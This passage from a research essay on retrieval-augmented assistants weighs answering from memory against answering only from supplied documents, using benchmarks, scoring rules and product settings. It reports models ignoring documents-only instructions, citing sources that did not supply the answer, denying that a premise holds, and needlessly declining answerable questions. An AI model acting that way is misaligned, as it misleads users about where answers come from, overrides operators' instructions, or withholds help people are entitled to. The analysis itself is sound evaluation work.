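| All the right documents, plus irrelevant ones | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 |

One round of retrieval widened the advantage from memory. It also did so for Gemini 2.0 Flash and two gpt-oss models, by 1.3 to 5.3 points. Gu and colleagues conclude that this kind of retrieval reinforces models' reliance on memory. Bridging would have that effect, because the search found only 56.1% of the necessary documents in the real world, and a model that knows the subject can fill in some of what is missing.

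But the search also worked less well in the invented world, where it found 45.0% of the necessary documents. The retriever uses a language model to index the pages, so it may depend on familiar names too. If the search had found as large a share as in the real world, and the score of 24.4 had risen in proportion, the score would have been about 30. The advantage would then have been about 19 points instead of 25.4, slightly less than the advantage without documents. Weaker search could therefore account for all of the widening, though probably not for the whole advantage.

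When the prompt contained all the right documents, all four models did better with invented names than with real ones, by 2.0 to 10.3 points, perhaps because memory sometimes interferes with reading. On these questions, real-world knowledge helped only when the documents were incomplete.

This result casts doubt on the fall in the SeedRG table. If GPT-5 had lost 40 points only because it could no longer use its memory, GPT-5 mini should also have lost something in the invented world. More likely, GPT-4o mini, which generated the SeedRG questions, left many of them or their documents incoherent. Anyone who builds such a benchmark should report accuracy with the right documents as well as the gain.

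### Where invented names leak

Renaming fails if the new name or other details in the text point to the original. If Tokyo became "Torioka", a model could still guess that the city is in Japan. It could also recognise Everest from its height of 8,848 metres, or Einstein from a mention that einsteinium was named after him. Gu and colleagues left out measurements like the mountain's height and removed pages with clues like einsteinium. They then told a model that the names were false, asked it to identify the real subject of each page, and dropped every page it got right. The near-zero scores without documents suggest that little identifying information remained.

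A leakage check has to measure whether models already know the answers. *Knowing Before Answering* (Huq, Child and colleagues, 2026) replaced the entities in 2,391 questions from three public datasets, paired each question with sufficient, insufficient and contradictory documents, and tested whether models could distinguish the three cases. To check for leakage, it removed the documents and found accuracies of 0.24 to 0.36, close to chance. But these figures appear to measure how often models chose the correct label from the three. A model that always chose "insufficient" would score one-third whether or not it knew the answers.

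### Removing questions the model can already answer

The last step of SeedRG also works on its own. A tester asks every question closed-book and discards those the model answers correctly, as Jain and Garimella did. This needs no invented names and leaves the original documents unchanged.

A filter like SeedRG's misses facts that a model recalls only some of the time. If a model answers a question correctly in 30% of attempts, it has a 0.7³ ≈ 34% chance of failing three times in a row, so about a third of such questions would pass the filter. The filter also misses questions like the one about *Claudine's Return*, where the model can recall all but one of the facts needed and a document supplies the missing one.

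A filter is also specific to the model it was run with. If SeedRG used GPT-4o mini for filtering as well as writing, that could explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, still answered 13.5% of the renamed HotpotQA questions without documents. But not all such answers come from memory. The three models scored 14% to 17% on the renamed QASC questions, where guessing among the eight options would give 12.5%.

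Filtering out questions a model can answer from memory also removes the best-known subjects first, so a system's score on the remaining questions may not predict how well it handles ordinary questions.

### Asking about facts newer than the model

A model cannot remember a fact that did not exist when its training data ended. Using recent documents does not guarantee that a question tests such a fact, because a new article can report old facts. For instance, Do and colleagues' questions came from recent Wikipedia articles, but GPT-5 could answer many of them without being given any documents.

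DeclineCraft, the *Minecraft* benchmark by Thakur and colleagues, controls the date of the facts it tests. Its document collection is the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. It has 700 questions that this version can answer and 300 about features from pages created later. One of the 300 is how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is four, but the old wiki covers only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor. The researchers used a second model to check that the old wiki did not contain the answers, and reviewed all 300 questions by hand.

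Each question begins with a short scene, such as a player riding across the plains, which draws the search towards related but insufficient pages. This makes it harder for models to abstain. When the team removed the scenes, ten models' average rate of correct abstention rose from 50.9% to 57.4%.

Some of the 27 models came out after March 2025 without a published training cut-off, so they could have been trained on the new pages. The team compared these models' closed-book scores on the 300 questions with the 19.8% that GPT-OSS 120B had reached by guessing. None scored higher, so the audit found no evidence of exposure. However, it could easily miss limited exposure, because a model that guesses less well could have learned a tenth of the answers and still scored below 19.8%.

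The researchers tested the models without retrieval, with one round of retrieval, and with up to two more rounds that a model could request if it judged its passages insufficient.

| Condition | Correct abstention on the 300 | Accuracy on the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One round | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Further rounds on request | 46.4% | 69.3% |

The further rounds hardly improved accuracy and undid about a quarter of the gain in abstention. After one round, for example, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to answer a question about the Sulfur Cube, a creature added to the game after the cut-off. After more searching, it found the page on Magma Cubes, treated the two as the same, and described the wrong creature. The extra text may matter more than the extra searching, because retrieving ten passages at once instead of five also lowered abstention, from 56.8% to 51.7%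 in the 11 models tested.

### Denial is not abstention

Some models neither gave the requested value nor abstained. Qwen3 32B wrote that copper horse armor "is not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore provide 0 points, then offered the value for golden horse armor. Thakur and colleagues call this *premise denial* and do not count it as abstention. The model treated the armor's absence from its sources as proof that it does not exist, but a wiki from March 2025 cannot establish what the game contains today. A software agent might act on the answer without detecting the mistake, which a player who owns the armor will notice.

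Whether premise denials count as abstentions affects the results. Denials made up 32.4% of responses to the 300 questions without retrieval and 13.8% after one round. If they counted as abstentions, the three rates in the table would be 49.5%, 70.2% and 63.9%. Retrieval would still help and further rounds would still hurt, but other findings would change. When models answered without documents, letting them reason first lowered correct abstention by 14 points on average, mostly because they switched from admitting ignorance to denying the premise. That drop disappears if denials count as abstentions.

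### Which answers should lose points?

DeclineCraft and canary questions both test whether a system declines when its documents lack the answer. Do Rosario and colleagues penalise even true answers from memory, whereas Thakur and colleagues tell models in the prompt that they may use what they know. On the 700 answerable questions, Thakur and colleagues give a correct answer from memory the same credit as one from the wiki. They penalise only answers that neither memory nor the wiki supports.

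DeclineCraft penalizes a model even for a lucky guess, because nothing the model has read establishes the answer. This is fair only while the facts are too new to be in the model's training data. Once a model has learned about copper horse armor in training, it can legitimately answer questions about it, and the benchmark needs a later cut-off. Thakur and colleagues designed the benchmark so that they can regenerate the questions as the game changes.

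An assistant that answers from memory whenever it knows something and otherwise declines would have a perfect abstention score on DeclineCraft, but it would fail every canary about a fact it knows.

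## Is falling back on memory a service or a hidden failure?

DeclineCraft and the canary test treat correct answers from memory differently because researchers want different things from an assistant. Some care most about whether the answer is correct, while others care whether the assistant kept to its documents or was open about where the answer came from.

### Valuing the correct answer

Joren and colleagues describe an ideal assistant that answers correctly whenever the context and the model's memory together contain enough information, and otherwise abstains or asks for more. By that standard, answering that Shakespeare wrote *Romeo and Juliet* is a success even if the retrieved biography does not mention the play.

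Their best argument is against the alternative, in which a system uses an autorater to check every context and abstains whenever the context is insufficient. Joren and colleagues call this "heavy-handed" because it would discard every correct answer that models give with insufficient context. On MuSiQue, where the autorater labelled 55.4% of contexts insufficient and GPT-4o answered 61.4% of those questions correctly, the system would lose correct answers to about a third of all questions.

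"Sufficient Context: A New Lens on Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems" proposes withholding the answers that are most likely to be wrong. The language model rates its own confidence, and a simple statistical model predicts errors from that rating and an automated judgment of whether the retrieved documents contain enough information to answer the question. Compared with using confidence alone, this improved the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers on HotpotQA by over 5% when it answered about 70% of the questions. It made no difference for Gemma on MuSiQue. An operator can set a strict threshold for medical use and a loose one for creative writing.

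Treating a correct answer from memory as a service overlooks whether the model followed its instructions. Joren and colleagues told their models to use only the search results. A model that answers correctly from memory despite that instruction may also ignore it when its memory is wrong.

### Keeping to an agreement

Do Rosario and colleagues, who ran the canary test, think a company buys a retrieval product under an implicit contract: "answer from my documents or say you cannot". Any answer that the documents do not support breaks this contract, even if it is true.

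The best argument for calling this a hidden failure concerns the habit of answering from memory rather than any single answer. A product that fills gaps from memory will often be right about public facts. If it does the same with contracts or medical records, it will invent answers, because its memory doesn't contain the correct ones. A buyer who compares products by their accuracy on public facts could therefore choose the one most likely to fabricate answers about private files.

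Because they did not test private documents, do Rosario and colleagues present this as a hypothesis. The *Minecraft* experiments by Thakur and colleagues give it partial support. When allowed to use memory and given one round of retrieval, their models answered more than four in ten questions about features too new for them to know, and abstained on the rest.

One could also enforce the agreement by building a model with almost no memory. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes small models trained on anonymised text so that they learn few facts about named people and things. A 3-billion-parameter model's score on a closed-book test of general facts fell from 40.3% to 3.8%. In a separate comparison, such a model was better at estimating whether its answers from documents were right. It could still guess, but it could no longer supply useful linking facts from memory, such as Christina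 Applegate's television role.

### Disclosing the source

Wallat and colleagues accept answers from memory as long as the model does not credit them to a document. In their view, a model that uses its memory should cite itself or give no citation. A false citation encourages readers to trust the answer more than they should.

Omitting the citation is the less clear of these two options, because a citation can be missing for other reasons. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asks how long Gabby is in a coma in the novel *The Choice*. The answer cites documents for the words "novel" and "the choice" but not for "three months", which is what the user wanted to know. A reader can't tell whether the model remembered the figure or just failed to cite its source.

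A label such as "from memory" is clearer, but nobody can yet verify it when both the documents and the model's memory contain the answer. It is easier to disclose a lack of support, for example with "The documents do not contain this, but I believe the answer is 1962." A person or a second model can check the first half of that sentence against the passages. This disclosure would not reveal post-rationalization, where a model answers from memory and then cites a document that agrees, but it would cover the cases where the documents lack the answer.

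### When does answering pay?

Do Rosario and colleagues' scoring rule, which builds on a 2025 analysis by Kalai and others, makes the cost of wrong answers explicit. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *k* points, and declining earns nothing. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score from answering is:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−k) = p − k(1 − p)

Answering pays if this is at least zero, the score for declining:

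p − k(1 − p) ≥ 0

p(1 + k) ≥ k

p ≥ k / (k + 1)

If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains (*k* = 1), answering raises the model's expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. That threshold rises to 80% when *k* is 4 and 90% when *k* is 9. Ordinary accuracy takes off no points for wrong answers (*k* = 0), so any guess that might be right raises the expected score.

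The three products in the canary test gave 74 answers to questions that their documents did not cover, and 45 of these (61%) were true. Solving the rule for *k* gives k ≤ p / (1 − p), or 45/29 ≈ 1.6. On average, answering was better than declining only if the penalty for a wrong answer was less than about 1.6 times the credit for a right one. With *k* = 4, the 74 answers would score 45 − 4 × 29 = −71 points, compared with zero for declining them all. This calculation gives credit for true answers, unlike Do Rosario and colleagues' own scores.

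The sample is too small to settle this, because the 74 answers came from only 18 questions and 53 of the answers came from Google's product. If we treat the data as 18 independent questions, the true rate could plausibly be from 39% to 80%, which puts the break-even value of *k* between about 0.6 and 3.9.

How often answers from memory are correct also depends on the questions. On the full set of 1,000, only 34% of the answers GPT-5.4 gave without documents were correct, so answering was worthwhile only if *k* was below about 0.5. On GRACE, the benchmark used in *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), answers given without documents were right about as often as they were wrong, so the break-even value of *k* was about 1.

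CustomGPT.ai's product declined to answer 289 questions whose answers were in the collection, and in 258 of those cases its search had returned nothing to cite. If it had answered all 289 from a memory as good as GPT-5.4's, it would have given about 98 more correct answers and 191 more wrong ones. Its accuracy would have risen, but with *k* = 4 points deducted for each wrong answer, it would have lost 666 points overall, or about 0.22 per question.

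Some answers from memory can also be worth giving even when the average one is not. Imagine 100 answers from memory, half with a 95% chance of being right and half with a 27% chance. The average is 61%, as in the canary test, and with *k* = 4 giving all of them would score −95. Giving only the 50 safer answers would score 37.5. A ban on memory would forgo those points, but a system can earn them only if it can tell the two groups apart, which Joren and colleagues' method attempts to do.

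### When documents displace a correct memory

Joren and colleagues' ideal assumes that a model can add its memory to the documents. But documents can also make a model abandon a correct answer. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, measured this with 100 questions about common misconceptions. Without documents, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and Llama 3.1 8B answered 49. Each model then received three Wikipedia passages per question, found by searching for the question together with its correct answer.

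| Passages | GPT-4o: correct answers lost | Llama 3.1 8B: correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Three from Wikipedia | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| Two from Wikipedia, one false | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| One from Wikipedia, two false | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Three false | 56.8% | 56.3% |

Ordinary Wikipedia text lowered GPT-4o's accuracy two-thirds as much as text written to mislead it. However, the "clean" Wikipedia passages may not have contained the answers. An automatic search selected them, and Yigit-Sert kept only the first three or four sentences of each and acknowledges that the evidence may be incomplete. The prompt also told the models to use the passages, and any response that didn't state the right fact counted as wrong, so the model may have declined to answer some questions it had got right without documents. Some of its earlier correct answers may also have been lucky guesses that it might not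 have repeated on a second attempt, even without documents.

Both models are also old. In tests by Do and colleagues, GPT-5 lost a much smaller share of its correct closed-book answers after a failed search than GPT-4.1 did. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) calculates the same kind of rate for multi-hop science questions and also finds large differences between models. Some often abandoned correct knowledge in favor of misleading passages, while others mostly ignored irrelevant text. In a multi-hop question, a single irrelevant passage early on can make a model drop a correct first guess.

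Instructions can have an even stronger effect. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that was instructed to answer only from the context. Without documents, and therefore without that instruction, it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly, about six percentage points more than with retrieved passages. When asked which team Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" without documents and "Not enough information" with them. It abstained in all 147 runs where the passages were true but off topic.

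This result is perfect for anyone who values the agreement, but a reader who wants correct answers would object that the model did not give information it had in memory in 147 runs. The result also suggests that some "displaced" memories are intact and that the model is only following its prompt. But instructions may not be the only cause. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a 2024 study by Cheng and others in which six models did not use what they had learned in over 60% of cases when the prompt contained a context, whether or not it was relevant.

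Answering only from the documents protects users from errors in the model's memory, but not from misleading documents. On GRACE, a reader that used only the context scored 71.1 when the passages were clean and −66.7 when they led to the wrong person or thing. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

### Four cases

The three views lead to different behaviour when the documents lack the answer.

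| Question | Valuing the correct answer | Keeping to the agreement | Disclosing the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*? | Answer "Shakespeare" | Say that the documents do not state it | Answer "Shakespeare" and add that the documents do not state it |
| How long is this company's probation period? | Abstain, since memory holds only typical figures | Say that the documents do not state it | Abstain, or give a typical figure labelled as general knowledge |
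| How many food allergens must US labels declare? | Answer if the remembered number is probably current | Say that the documents do not state it | Give the remembered number and the date it applied |
| What is the highest safe dose of this drug? | Answer only if very likely to be right | Say that the documents do not state it | Answer, with a warning that the guideline supplied does not cover it |

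The agreement looks least attractive for the public fact, because the user loses an answer that is almost certainly right. But some users want to know what the documents contain. A teacher who asks whether a textbook names the play's author needs to be told that it doesn't, and answering only "Shakespeare" would mislead them.

For the company policy, all three views favour abstaining, but the view that values correct answers does so only if the model realises that it does not know. Many companies use a probation period of three or six months, so a model could guess one of these with some confidence, and an employee could plan around the wrong date. A labelled guess is safer, though an employee in a hurry may forget that the number was a guess.

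Changed facts are hard for the threshold rule. A model trained on text from before 2023 has good reason to be confident that US labels must declare eight allergens, because that was once true. Its confidence is little help in judging whether the rule has changed since. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), which tests models on documents that change over time, found that models can recall that a document exists without being able to identify which version applied on a given date. When a prompt contained a planted false value and no document, the model accepted that value in 65% of cases and gave the authoritative one in 14%. That second figure rose to 66% with the correct document in the prompt, or 50% when a search had to find the text. For this kind of question, another search helps more than a better memory, and a "from memory" label helps only if it includes a date.

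In medicine and law, wrong answers are expensive. With *k* = 9, an answer about a dose needs a 90% chance of being right. But the rule assumes that declining costs nothing, which is not always true. If declining costs *a* points, answering pays when p − k(1 − p) ≥ −a, which gives:

p ≥ (k − a) / (k + 1)

Suppose someone asks how to stop heavy bleeding, and the documents only list the contents of a first-aid kit. If the harm of a wrong answer is *k* = 9 and the harm of no answer is *a* = 4, the confidence needed to answer falls from 90% to 50%. High stakes therefore do not always favour withholding an answer. For a lawyer preparing a court filing, however, a delay usually does less harm than an error.

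### Is the fault the memory, the error or the citation?

An answer can have one of these faults without the others. If the model correctly names Shakespeare and says it is relying on its memory, it can be faulted only if it was told not to use its memory. A company is entitled to give that instruction, perhaps because it must be able to trace every statement to an approved text. Without such an instruction, it is hard to say what harm using memory has done.

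An error harms the reader whether it came from a document or from the model's memory. A model that copies a wrong dose from an outdated guideline has answered from the documents as agreed and cited its source accurately, but the patient is no better off. The case against using memory therefore rests mostly on the prediction that an assistant that fills gaps when it knows the answer will also fill them when it does not. Models vary in whether they do this, and canary questions about private or invented facts can test for it.

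Misreporting the source may do no harm while the answer is true, but it does harm later, when an answer is wrong and the reader takes the citation as a reason not to check. It is also the only one of the three faults that can be removed without losing any correct answers, so even someone who cares only about correctness has no reason to defend it.

### What readers infer from citations

A false citation does more damage when people don't check it. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) describes an experiment in which 197 participants saw a chatbot's answers with citations. The researchers tracked whether participants used the mouse to inspect the citations, and only 83 (42.1%) checked even one. People may check less often outside an experiment, where nobody has asked them to judge the answers.

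Participants who checked more citations gave the answers lower trust ratings. Some of the citations were random, and when participants checked these, they trusted the answers about as much as answers with no citations. Checking may have exposed the bad citations, but people who already doubted an answer may also have been more likely to check it.

*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Kim and others, in which sources made people more confident in the answers they gave with an AI's help and seemed to make the AI more credible. People who checked the sources were better at judging when to rely on the AI but still sometimes trusted it when they should not have.

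These findings support the demand for disclosure, since a citation can raise confidence even in readers who never open it. But they cover how readers trust and check answers, not where readers think the answers came from. This gap matters because a correct but unfaithful citation misleads only readers who think the model got the statement from the cited page. It is also unclear whether readers would notice a "from memory" label or trust the answer less because of it.

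### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks the possible outcomes of a factual question:

1. A confident right answer
2. A hedged right answer
3. No answer
4. A hedged wrong answer
5. A confident wrong answer

The ranking is not based on where an answer came from, so a confident, true answer from memory comes first whether or not the retrieved documents support it. This is close to Joren and colleagues' ideal. Silence ranks above any wrong answer, so *k* is greater than zero, but the document does not set a value. Under its guidance, the assistant should be more explicit about its uncertainty when it is less certain or when a mistake would do more harm.

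The document also lets developers give the assistant instructions that outrank the default advice on uncertainty. A developer who tells the assistant to answer only from the supplied files is therefore entitled to have it decline a question it could answer from memory.

The rules on disclosure are less definite. The assistant should be forthright about its knowledge and confidence, especially when the user would otherwise be surprised. A user who uploads a contract would probably be surprised to learn that a clause in the summary came from the model's general knowledge of contracts. The document also lists outdated information as a source of uncertainty. In one example, the assistant breaks the rules by giving Paraguay's population from a 2022 census when it could have searched for a current figure.

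In another example, the model has memorised the answer. A user asks for the MD5 hash of the word "hello", a fixed string that appears in many programming tutorials. The assistant may give the string alone, or it may explain that the string is widespread on the web and that "I recall" it. Both responses comply, so the assistant may say here that it is relying on memory but does not have to.

The example has no retrieved documents, so it does not show whether silence would be acceptable when the answer comes with a list of citations. OpenAI revised the *Model Spec* in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, adding a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarifying how assistants should handle unsupported premises.

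## Should an assistant answer only from its documents?

The designer of a document assistant has to decide what it should do when the documents don't contain the answer. *Strict grounding* limits it to what the retrieved documents support, while *open use of memory* also lets it add anything from the model's memory. A compromise is to answer from the documents first and label anything from memory. The designer can also let the model draft an answer and have a separate component control whether the user sees it.

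Suppose someone asks how often to descale a coffee machine and whether the guarantee covers limescale damage. The search finds the guarantee, which excludes such damage, but misses the manual's page on descaling. According to the model's memory, many coffee machines need descaling every two to three months. The table shows possible outcomes of this invented case.

| Design | Sample instruction | Answer |
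|---|---|---|
| Strict grounding | Use only the passages. If they leave part of the question open, say so. | The guarantee does not cover limescale damage. The documents do not say how often to descale. |
| Open use of memory | Use the passages and anything else you know. | Descale it every two to three months. The guarantee does not cover limescale damage. |
| Documents first, then labelled memory | Answer from the passages. Put anything else under "Not from the documents". | The guarantee does not cover limescale damage. *Not from the documents:* many coffee machines need descaling every two to three months. |
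| Separate component | Give your best answer and the probability that it is right. (The software shows the answer only if its score is high enough.) | With a high score, the same as for open use of memory. With a low one: "I can't answer this reliably." |

The open answer reads best but is the hardest to check. It presents a generalisation about coffee machines as a fact about this one, and the missing page may specify descaling every month. The strict answer at least tells the user to find the manual. Unless the separate component scored each claim separately, a low score would also lead it to withhold the half about the guarantee, which the documents support.

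A separate component can check drafts written under any of these instructions. One that tests whether the documents support the draft enforces strict grounding, while one that estimates whether the draft is right will let a confident answer from memory through.

### What current products let a designer set

Google's Gemini Notebook, which answers questions about a user's own files, is close to strict grounding by default. It was called NotebookLM until July 2026, when Woodward announced the new name in *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook* (2026). According to Google's *Use chat in Gemini Notebook*, chat responses "only use data from your sources". Users can choose which sources count and set the style and length of answers, but the chat settings have no option to let the model answer from memory. If a user asks for a new ending to a short story, the product may reply only that it can't answer.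 Google's *Frequently asked questions*, written under the old name, likewise states that the product gives no response if the answer isn't in the sources.

However, a refusal does not prove that the sources lack the answer. Google's *Learn about Gemini Notebook* lists other causes. Sensitive language in a source can trigger a safety filter. In a notebook with many sources, the product retrieves only what seems most relevant, so it can miss the right passage if the question is vague. Someone who wants to know whether a contract contains a penalty clause should rephrase the question or search the file before concluding that there isn't one.

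Google says Gemini Notebook also has experimental functions that search the web, run code and create files, and that users can chat this way with or without sources. Notebooks also synchronise with the Gemini app, where chats can include web searches and any of Gemini's tools, according to Google's *Create and use notebooks in Gemini Apps*. The same files could therefore lead to a refusal in one app and an answer from the web in the other. The web answer would still come from a retrieved document rather than the model's memory, but it will surprise a user who expected answers from the uploaded files alone.

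Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building business assistants, has a "general knowledge" setting that controls whether an assistant can answer from the model's memory. Microsoft's *Add knowledge to an agent* explains that an assistant with this setting on tries to answer even if nobody has supplied the information. Microsoft advises turning it off if the assistant should answer only from supplied information. Turning off general knowledge doesn't turn off a second setting, which lets the assistant search every public website that Bing indexes and mixes the results with those from websites the designer chose.

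Designers can also mark a source as "official", meaning people can use its information without verifying it. The mark applies only to information from that source. If the assistant adds a detail from its own memory to an answer based on the source, readers might trust that detail more than they should.

Microsoft says that when general knowledge is on, the assistant draws on both the model's training and any sources the designer has supplied. Copilot Studio has a fallback topic for questions that the assistant doesn't recognise, which a designer might use to offer a conversation with a member of staff. Microsoft describes assistants that answered from the model's training instead of starting this topic, and recommends turning general knowledge off.

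Turning off an assistant's general knowledge setting may not always work. In an undated support article, Microsoft describes a customer who had turned the setting off but still found the assistant mixing learned facts with the specified source. Microsoft says the setting "may not be functioning as intended" and first suggests confirming that it is off.

Assistants built in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, have had a similar problem. In an online question session hosted by Microsoft (2025), an employee suggested adding a rule to the assistant's instructions that forbids general knowledge. A participant tried this on the spot and reported that the assistant still used general knowledge. Two complaints don't show how often this happens, and Microsoft may have fixed both problems since. But neither a switch nor a written rule removes facts from a model's weights, so a designer has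 to test whether the model stops using them.

### What strict instructions do

*In RAG We Trust?* reports a small experiment in which a strict instruction worked every time. The experiment used a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B that runs on a laptop. The instruction was to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". In the test without documents, the instruction was to use the model's own knowledge instead.

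| What the model received | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Three passages found by the search | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| Three true but irrelevant passages | 0% | 100% |
| No passages | 83.7% | 0% |

Each row covers 147 runs but only 37 different questions. If we count each question as one independent test, the 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%.

The instruction also prevented some correct answers when the search ran normally. The model answered eight questions correctly without documents but not with them, and the search had missed the evidence for all eight.

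Strict grounding also prevents a model from using its own memory to counter a false document. In the same experiment, software altered some of the retrieved passages, for example by moving the Eiffel Tower to Madrid. When one passage was false, the model lost 35.7% of the answers it had gotten right with intact passages, and when all three were false, it lost 72.0%. Many of these losses were refusals. With three false passages, the model abstained in 62.9% of runs and repeated a planted falsehood in 15.2%. But across the experiment, 57.6% of the answers that repeated a falsehood also declined to commit, so a user would have read the false value next to a statement that the context was insufficient.

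Thakur and colleagues tried a documents-only prompt on 299 *Minecraft* questions that could be answered from their wiki and 243 that could not. They tested six open models, some at more than one setting, and supplied one retrieved passage per question. Under this prompt, the models declined to answer 93–99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33–78% of the answerable ones. When the prompt allowed them to use memory, they declined only 5–19% of the answerable questions.

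Much of the loss comes from the search, which returned the passage behind the question in only 46% of cases. A model that follows the prompt has to decline many of the other 54%. But poor search cannot explain all of the loss. A model that declined 78% of the questions must have declined at least 24 of every 100 even though it had the right passage, or about half of the 46 for which it had that passage. A model that declined only 33% must have answered at least 21 of every 100 without the right passage. It could have found some of those answers in another passage that states the same fact, and recalled or guessed the rest.

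With better search, strict grounding would cause fewer needless refusals. With five passages per question, the right one was among them for 91.0% of the benchmark's answerable questions. Thakur and colleagues did not test the strict prompt with five passages, but it should have led to far fewer such refusals.

Some of the extra answers that a permissive prompt produces are wrong. In a separate test, eight models received one passage per question and could also use their memory. On average, they scored about 55% on the answerable questions and correctly abstained on about 58% of the unanswerable ones. On the other unanswerable questions, they invented an answer or denied that the thing in the question existed. The two tests used different models, so the comparison is rough, but the strict prompt clearly prevented many more unsupported answers.

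Some needless refusals are not caused by a rule to answer only from the documents. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was allowed to use its memory, was asked which creature would make a cave spider run away. According to the top passage, cave spiders "are scared of armadillos", but the model replied that the context did not contain the answer.

### Why other systems answered anyway

Joren and colleagues also told their models to use only the search results, and Google's product received a similar instruction in the canary test. These systems still answered many questions that their documents did not cover.

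The passages may explain part of the difference. A missing answer is obvious when all three passages are off topic, as in *In RAG We Trust?*. It may be harder to notice when the context supplies part of a reasoning chain, as it often did in the tests by Joren and colleagues. But Setiawan's small models almost always abstained when told to, even though their passages were also on topic.

Telling a model how to decline may also help, since models are more likely to refuse when given the words to use. But the message to Google's product also explained how to decline. The remaining possible explanations are the model itself and any other instructions a product adds to the prompt. None of these experiments varied the model, the wording or the passages while keeping the other two the same, so they can't show which matters most.

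A strict instruction that works in one product may therefore fail in another. A designer can test this with canary questions, which should include some about famous facts because a model is most likely to answer those from memory. It makes sense to repeat the test after each update to the underlying model, since the result could change.

### Making the label reliable

The simplest way to label an answer from memory is to ask the model to do it. The label is then just more generated text, and the model can leave it out or put it on the wrong sentence. Software can do better by running the model twice:

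1. The model receives the documents and a strict instruction. If it answers, the software shows the answer.
2. If it declines, the software asks the question again without documents and shows the result under the heading "Not from your documents".

The second heading is accurate whatever the model writes, because the model had no documents in that run. The first answer can still contain unlabelled facts from memory, so this design depends on the model following the strict instruction.

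*In RAG We Trust?* reports that a model given retrieved passages was right in 77.6% of runs and abstained in 12.2%. If a second run without documents had been right every time the model abstained, the total would have been 89.8%, higher than with retrieved passages or memory alone. The actual gain would probably be smaller, and it could be negative on private files, where the second run would produce guesses.

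This design also prevents bridging. In the *Claudine's Return* example, a strict first run would decline because the documents don't give the role, and the second run would lack the cast list. Keeping the documents in the second run solves this but requires a vaguer heading, such as "Includes information from outside your documents".

### Withholding answers that are likely to be wrong

The method that Joren and colleagues propose for withholding doubtful answers is a separate component of this kind. It works in four steps.

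1. **Measure the model's confidence.** For commercial models, the prompt asks for the two most likely answers and the probability of each, and the software keeps the likelier one. For open models, the team sampled 20 answers to each question and asked the model five times whether an answer was correct. This second method requires at least 25 runs per question.
2. **Label the context.** FLAMe, a model trained to grade text, decides whether the context is sufficient.
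3. **Combine the two.** A logistic regression, fitted to questions with known answers, predicts whether the model's answer is wrong.
4. **Apply a threshold.** The system shows the answer if the predicted risk is low enough and otherwise abstains.

Written as the probability that the answer is right, the third step is:

score = σ(b + w₁c + w₂s)

Here c is the model's confidence, between 0 and 1, and s is 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 if it is not. The fitting procedure chooses b, w₁ and w₂, and σ turns the sum into a probability, as it did for the AttriWiki probes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that b = −2, w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1, and that the system shows answers with a score of at least 0.70.

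| Confidence | Context | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Sufficient | 0.80 | Shown |
| 0.80 | Insufficient | 0.60 | Withheld |
| 0.98 | Insufficient | 0.72 | Shown |
| 0.60 | Sufficient | 0.69 | Withheld |

Insufficient context lowers the confidence score but doesn't rule out an answer. A model that is almost certain who wrote *Romeo and Juliet* can still answer, while one that is less sure needs support from the documents. If the scores are accurate probabilities, a designer who thinks a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good would set the threshold for answering at 0.80.

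Raising the threshold reduces *coverage*, the share of questions that the system answers, and usually raises *selective accuracy*, the share of those answers that are right. Joren and colleagues report that, at equal coverage, their method raised selective accuracy by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma compared with a filter that used only the model's confidence. The largest gain, over 10%, was for Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA when the system answered only the questions it was surest about. If the 5% gain for Gemini 1.5 Pro at 70% coverage is in percentage points, the system would get about 35 more answers right out of the 700 it gives for every 1,000 questions.

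On MuSiQue, the regression gave the sufficiency label no weight for Gemma, so the two filters were identical. Gemma answered only 18.4% of those questions correctly, and Joren and colleagues think its confidence alone predicted most of the errors. The method needs a model that is right reasonably often both with and without sufficient context, because otherwise there are few correct answers to select.

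The labels may also be weaker for multi-hop questions. FLAMe can process only short texts, so the team split each context into pieces of 1,600 tokens and labeled the whole context sufficient if any one piece was sufficient. If one piece names an actress and another gives her role, neither piece is sufficient alone, even though together they answer the question.

This design leaves the model unchanged, which is an advantage because training a model to abstain can make its other answers worse. The filter only decides which answers to show, and an operator can move the threshold at any time. But fitting the regression requires a set of questions with known answers, and a filter fitted to encyclopedic questions may misjudge questions about company files. The filter also cannot enforce a documents-only rule, because it passes any answer from memory that scores high enough.

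### Choosing by use

Whether an assistant should answer only from its documents depends mainly on whether the model could have learned the answer in training and on how much harm an unsupported answer would do. This restriction rules out few correct answers about private records but many about public facts. For public facts, it is usually better to let the assistant add an answer from memory and label it as such.

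For law and medicine, the safer starting point is an assistant that answers only from its documents, with a good search and a check that the cited passages support the answer. An assistant for the public needs an exception for emergencies such as heavy bleeding.

A tutoring assistant has to explain things in ways the textbook doesn't, so it would teach poorly if it answered only from the course material. It could use that material for definitions and methods, and add examples and analogies from memory, labeled as such.

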